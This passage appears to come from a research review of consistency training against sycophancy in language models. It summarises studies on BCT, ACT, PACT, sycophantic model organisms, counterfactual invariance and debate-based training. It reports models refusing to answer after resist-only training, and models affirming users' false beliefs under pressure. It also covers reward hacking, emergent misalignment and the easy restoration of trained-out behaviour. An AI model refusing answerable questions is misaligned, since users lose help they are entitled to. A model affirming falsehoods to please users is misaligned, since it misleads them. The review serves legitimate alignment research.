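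Gemma's attention patterns partly support this. On questions that these methods had corrected, attention to the cue fell by about a fifth in the heads that read it. On questions where the cue still worked, that attention fell by 2% or less. This is only a correlation, and across all questions the decline was much smaller than the researchers had predicted.

Since the circuit survives, later training might bring the old behaviour back. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, cue following rose in every consistency-trained model, but it also rose in the original models. Once the researchers allowed for the rise in the original models, they found no clear sign that the benefit had worn off.

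### Ignoring more than the cue

Both of those models are small and answered with a single letter. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1 below). In most examples, a system prompt told the model to please the user, who then stated a false belief. The researchers selected cases where the model correctly answered a neutral prompt but affirmed the falsehood under pressure.

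Tang and Khanna trained the models to give the same reasoning and answer under pressure as they give to a neutral prompt, which is essentially BCT. This nearly eliminated the false affirmations, but it also made the models worse at using context in general. The models stopped following harmless instructions and revealed surprises they had been told to keep secret. Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness". Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge didn't detect it because their questions come without a system prompt.

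The researchers developed a method called PACT to prevent this. It adds a short passage to the target reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides to answer on the merits. It also mixes in examples of the model following ordinary system prompts.

| Measure | QwQ: before / BCT-style / PACT | R1: before / BCT-style / PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers under pressure | 66.6% / 0.7% / 1.0% | 50.4% / 2.5% / 2.5% |
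| System-prompt rules followed | 94.2% / 74.8% / 93.6% | 82.4% / 54.8% / 81.4% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 / 2 / 28 | 28 / 2 / 25 |
| Agreement with a user who is right | 91.5% / 76.3% / 77.0% | 88.9% / 50.0% / 52.8% |

PACT restored almost everything except the model's agreement with users who are right. Most of the lost agreement was on questions the model couldn't answer on its own. On these questions, QwQ's agreement with correct suggestions fell from 82% to 30%, and its agreement with false ones fell from 58% to 4%.

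In Tang and Khanna's figures, QwQ accepted correct suggestions more often than false ones both before and after training. This suggests that the model can partly tell them apart on such questions, though Tang and Khanna say it can't. After PACT, it was about seven times as likely to accept a correct suggestion as a false one. But the two rates fell by 52 and 54 percentage points, so PACT still fails Gupta and colleagues' standard for selectivity. The drop in accepting correct suggestions is a considerable loss for users who know something the model doesn't.

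Deliberate retraining also undid the improvement easily. Ten training steps on examples of the old behaviour raised the rate of flagged answers from 2.9% to 59.3% in the QwQ model trained with PACT, and from 1.1% to 65.2% in the one trained with the BCT-style method. A hundred steps on honest answers to related questions had little effect on the BCT-style model.

### When the model is already sycophantic

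BCT and ACT assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a fault so that they can study it. Their sycophantic models had learned from examples in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. Almost the reverse happened in Gupta and colleagues' study, where mostly wrong suggestions taught models to ignore correct ones.

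Africa and Mani tested seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Besides BCT and ACT, they tested five methods in which the model generates its own training labels, for example by choosing its most confident reply or by revising a draft. Across all the methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. The table shows the average percentage-point change in each fault for BCT and ACT.

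| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. The result for BCT is less certain, because sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs.

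Africa and Mani attribute the pattern to how stable each fault is. A brittle fault appears with some wordings or samples and disappears with others, so training a model to agree with itself tends to remove it. A stable fault appears nearly every time, so the same training reinforces it. As a simplified example, suppose a method trains on whatever the majority of three replies do. If each reply has a 30% chance of showing the fault, the majority will show it 22% of the time. If the chance is 70%, that figure rises to 78%.

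Their evidence for this account is suggestive but indirect. Labels from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy, but this comparison doesn't measure how much a single model varies, which is what the account is about. They also found that choosing among more candidate replies made little consistent difference, so majority-style selection can't explain most of their results. They think the general style and content of the new labels matter more.

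Models in one condition wrote a draft, revised it when told to review and improve it, and then trained on the revision. This raised sycophancy by an average of 7.8 points, whereas training on a single unrevised reply lowered it by 0.7 points. This suggests that a sycophantic model can make its sycophancy worse by reviewing its own work before training on it. However, the researchers report a statistically significant difference from unrevised replies only for another method, which keeps answers that agree across formats.

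These findings don't contradict the benefits that Irpan and colleagues reported for BCT and ACT. They started with ordinary chat models, whose replies to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, as Africa and Mani point out in a footnote. The model organisms were often sycophantic even without a cue, so their clean replies were bad targets. The sample clean prompt asks for a divisor without offering an answer to agree with, so it isn't obvious what form this sycophancy took. The researchers describe the sycophantic outputs as a fixed template of validation and praise, which a model could produce without any claim from the user.

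Ordinary post-training seems to protect models against becoming more sycophantic through consistency training. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani sensibly recommend that developers reduce sycophancy before consistency training and test for it again afterwards.

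### Choosing what should stay the same

Some researchers nevertheless want to make consistency a general goal of training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers can't detect faults such as sycophancy by judging one reply at a time, because each reply may look reasonable until they compare it with the others. They distinguish two relations between a model's answers, where f is the model and g a change to the prompt:

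invariance: f(g(x)) = f(x)

equivariance: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Under equivariance, the answer changes in a corresponding way, g′. For example, a model that learns Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should also reject the claim that the Meiji era was feudal. The two relations closely match the invariance and responsiveness tests.

The distinction is useful, but Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy only as a failure of invariance. Their example requires the same answer whatever the user believes. Gupta and colleagues' results show the drawback of that rule, since a model that always follows it can't benefit from a correct suggestion. Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency with a loss based on correct answers, partly to rule out useless solutions such as evasive replies, but they leave open when consistency becomes "harmful rigidity". The experiment with the answer key suggests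 that correct answers alone may not be enough to prevent it.

A more selective approach enforces invariance only where a detail shouldn't matter. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, did this for gender and race. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned, say, a man or a woman, and labelled each pair by whether the replies should be the same, should differ, or could reasonably do either.

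Their simplest reward-matching method compares the average quality of the replies to the two prompts, as scored by a reward model:

loss = ½ × (average score for one prompt − average score for the other)²

If the averages are 2.0 and 1.4, the loss is 0.18. The replies can use different words as long as they score equally well. But the reward model may score the same reply differently when the prompt mentions a man instead of a woman. The researchers therefore refined the method by changing the gender or race mentioned in one set of replies and scoring both sets under the same prompt.

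In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning increased unjustified differences between groups. The new methods slowed this but did not prevent it. When the researchers trained on a mixture of pairs and enforced invariance only on those that should get the same reply, the replies that should differ did not get worse.

This approach is a promising way to preserve legitimate uses of context, but it is harder to label when a user's guess should matter than when gender should. The request itself usually determines whether gender matters. How much weight a guess deserves also depends on how reliable its source is and how confident the model is.

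### Training for both resistance and acceptance

Training can also show a model when to change its answer as well as when to keep it. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, the models wrote several possible replies, which produced a tree of conversations. A reply scored one point if its answer was correct, plus one point for every correct answer later in its branch.

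The researchers paired higher-scoring replies with lower-scoring ones from the same point in the debate. The better reply resisted a wrong argument in some pairs and accepted a correct one in others. They balanced the two kinds of pair and trained models to prefer the better replies. For comparison, they also trained some models only to resist and others only to accept.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B on new debates, half of which called for resistance and half for acceptance.

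| Training | Resisted wrong arguments | Accepted correct arguments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training improved both the model's resistance to wrong arguments and its acceptance of correct ones. Resist-only training almost eliminated its acceptance of correct arguments, and average resistance was no better than before, partly because some of the trained models refused to answer questions. Balanced training also improved both in Llama-3.1-8B. In Mistral-7B, it doubled resistance to wrong arguments but reduced acceptance of correct ones from 65.6% to 59.2%.

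Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined how the balanced 8B model decided whether to switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision with about 96% accuracy. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to have learned to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one. This is a reasonable way to use a suggestion, because the model considers an answer it might have missed without simply trusting the speaker who offered it.

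It isn't a complete solution, however. A model that compares answers only by plausibility will reject a surprising fact from an expert as readily as the same claim from a stranger. The training also needs questions with known answers, and most of the tests used trivia.

Two differences may explain why balanced training worked when BCT with an answer key didn't. The debates contained arguments as well as suggested answers, so the models had more to judge, and preference training shows a model a bad reply next to a good one. When Varshney and Yadav trained a model to follow changing rules, it learned to stop applying withdrawn ones only after it had seen such contrasts. Gupta and colleagues cite a similar result from Yang and Yeung's *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), where preference training taught a model when to accept persuasion but supervised training on the same targets did not. They also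 cite Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning with half the cues correct and rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. Their models still performed well when the cue was right.

Including both kinds of example doesn't guarantee success. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested whether models could resist unsupported pressure while still responding to genuine evidence. Improving one often harmed the other, even when training targeted both. The two behaviours relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads, and the directions for steering them were partly aligned. Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in open-weight models. The rates of sycophancy and useful updating correlated at 0.90 across models and remedies, including activation steering.

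The overlap makes selectivity difficult, but perhaps not impossible. *Sycophancy Suppression* adjusted its steering to separate the two directions and achieved modest gains on one benchmark, mainly by steering attention heads. The size of the gains varied by model.
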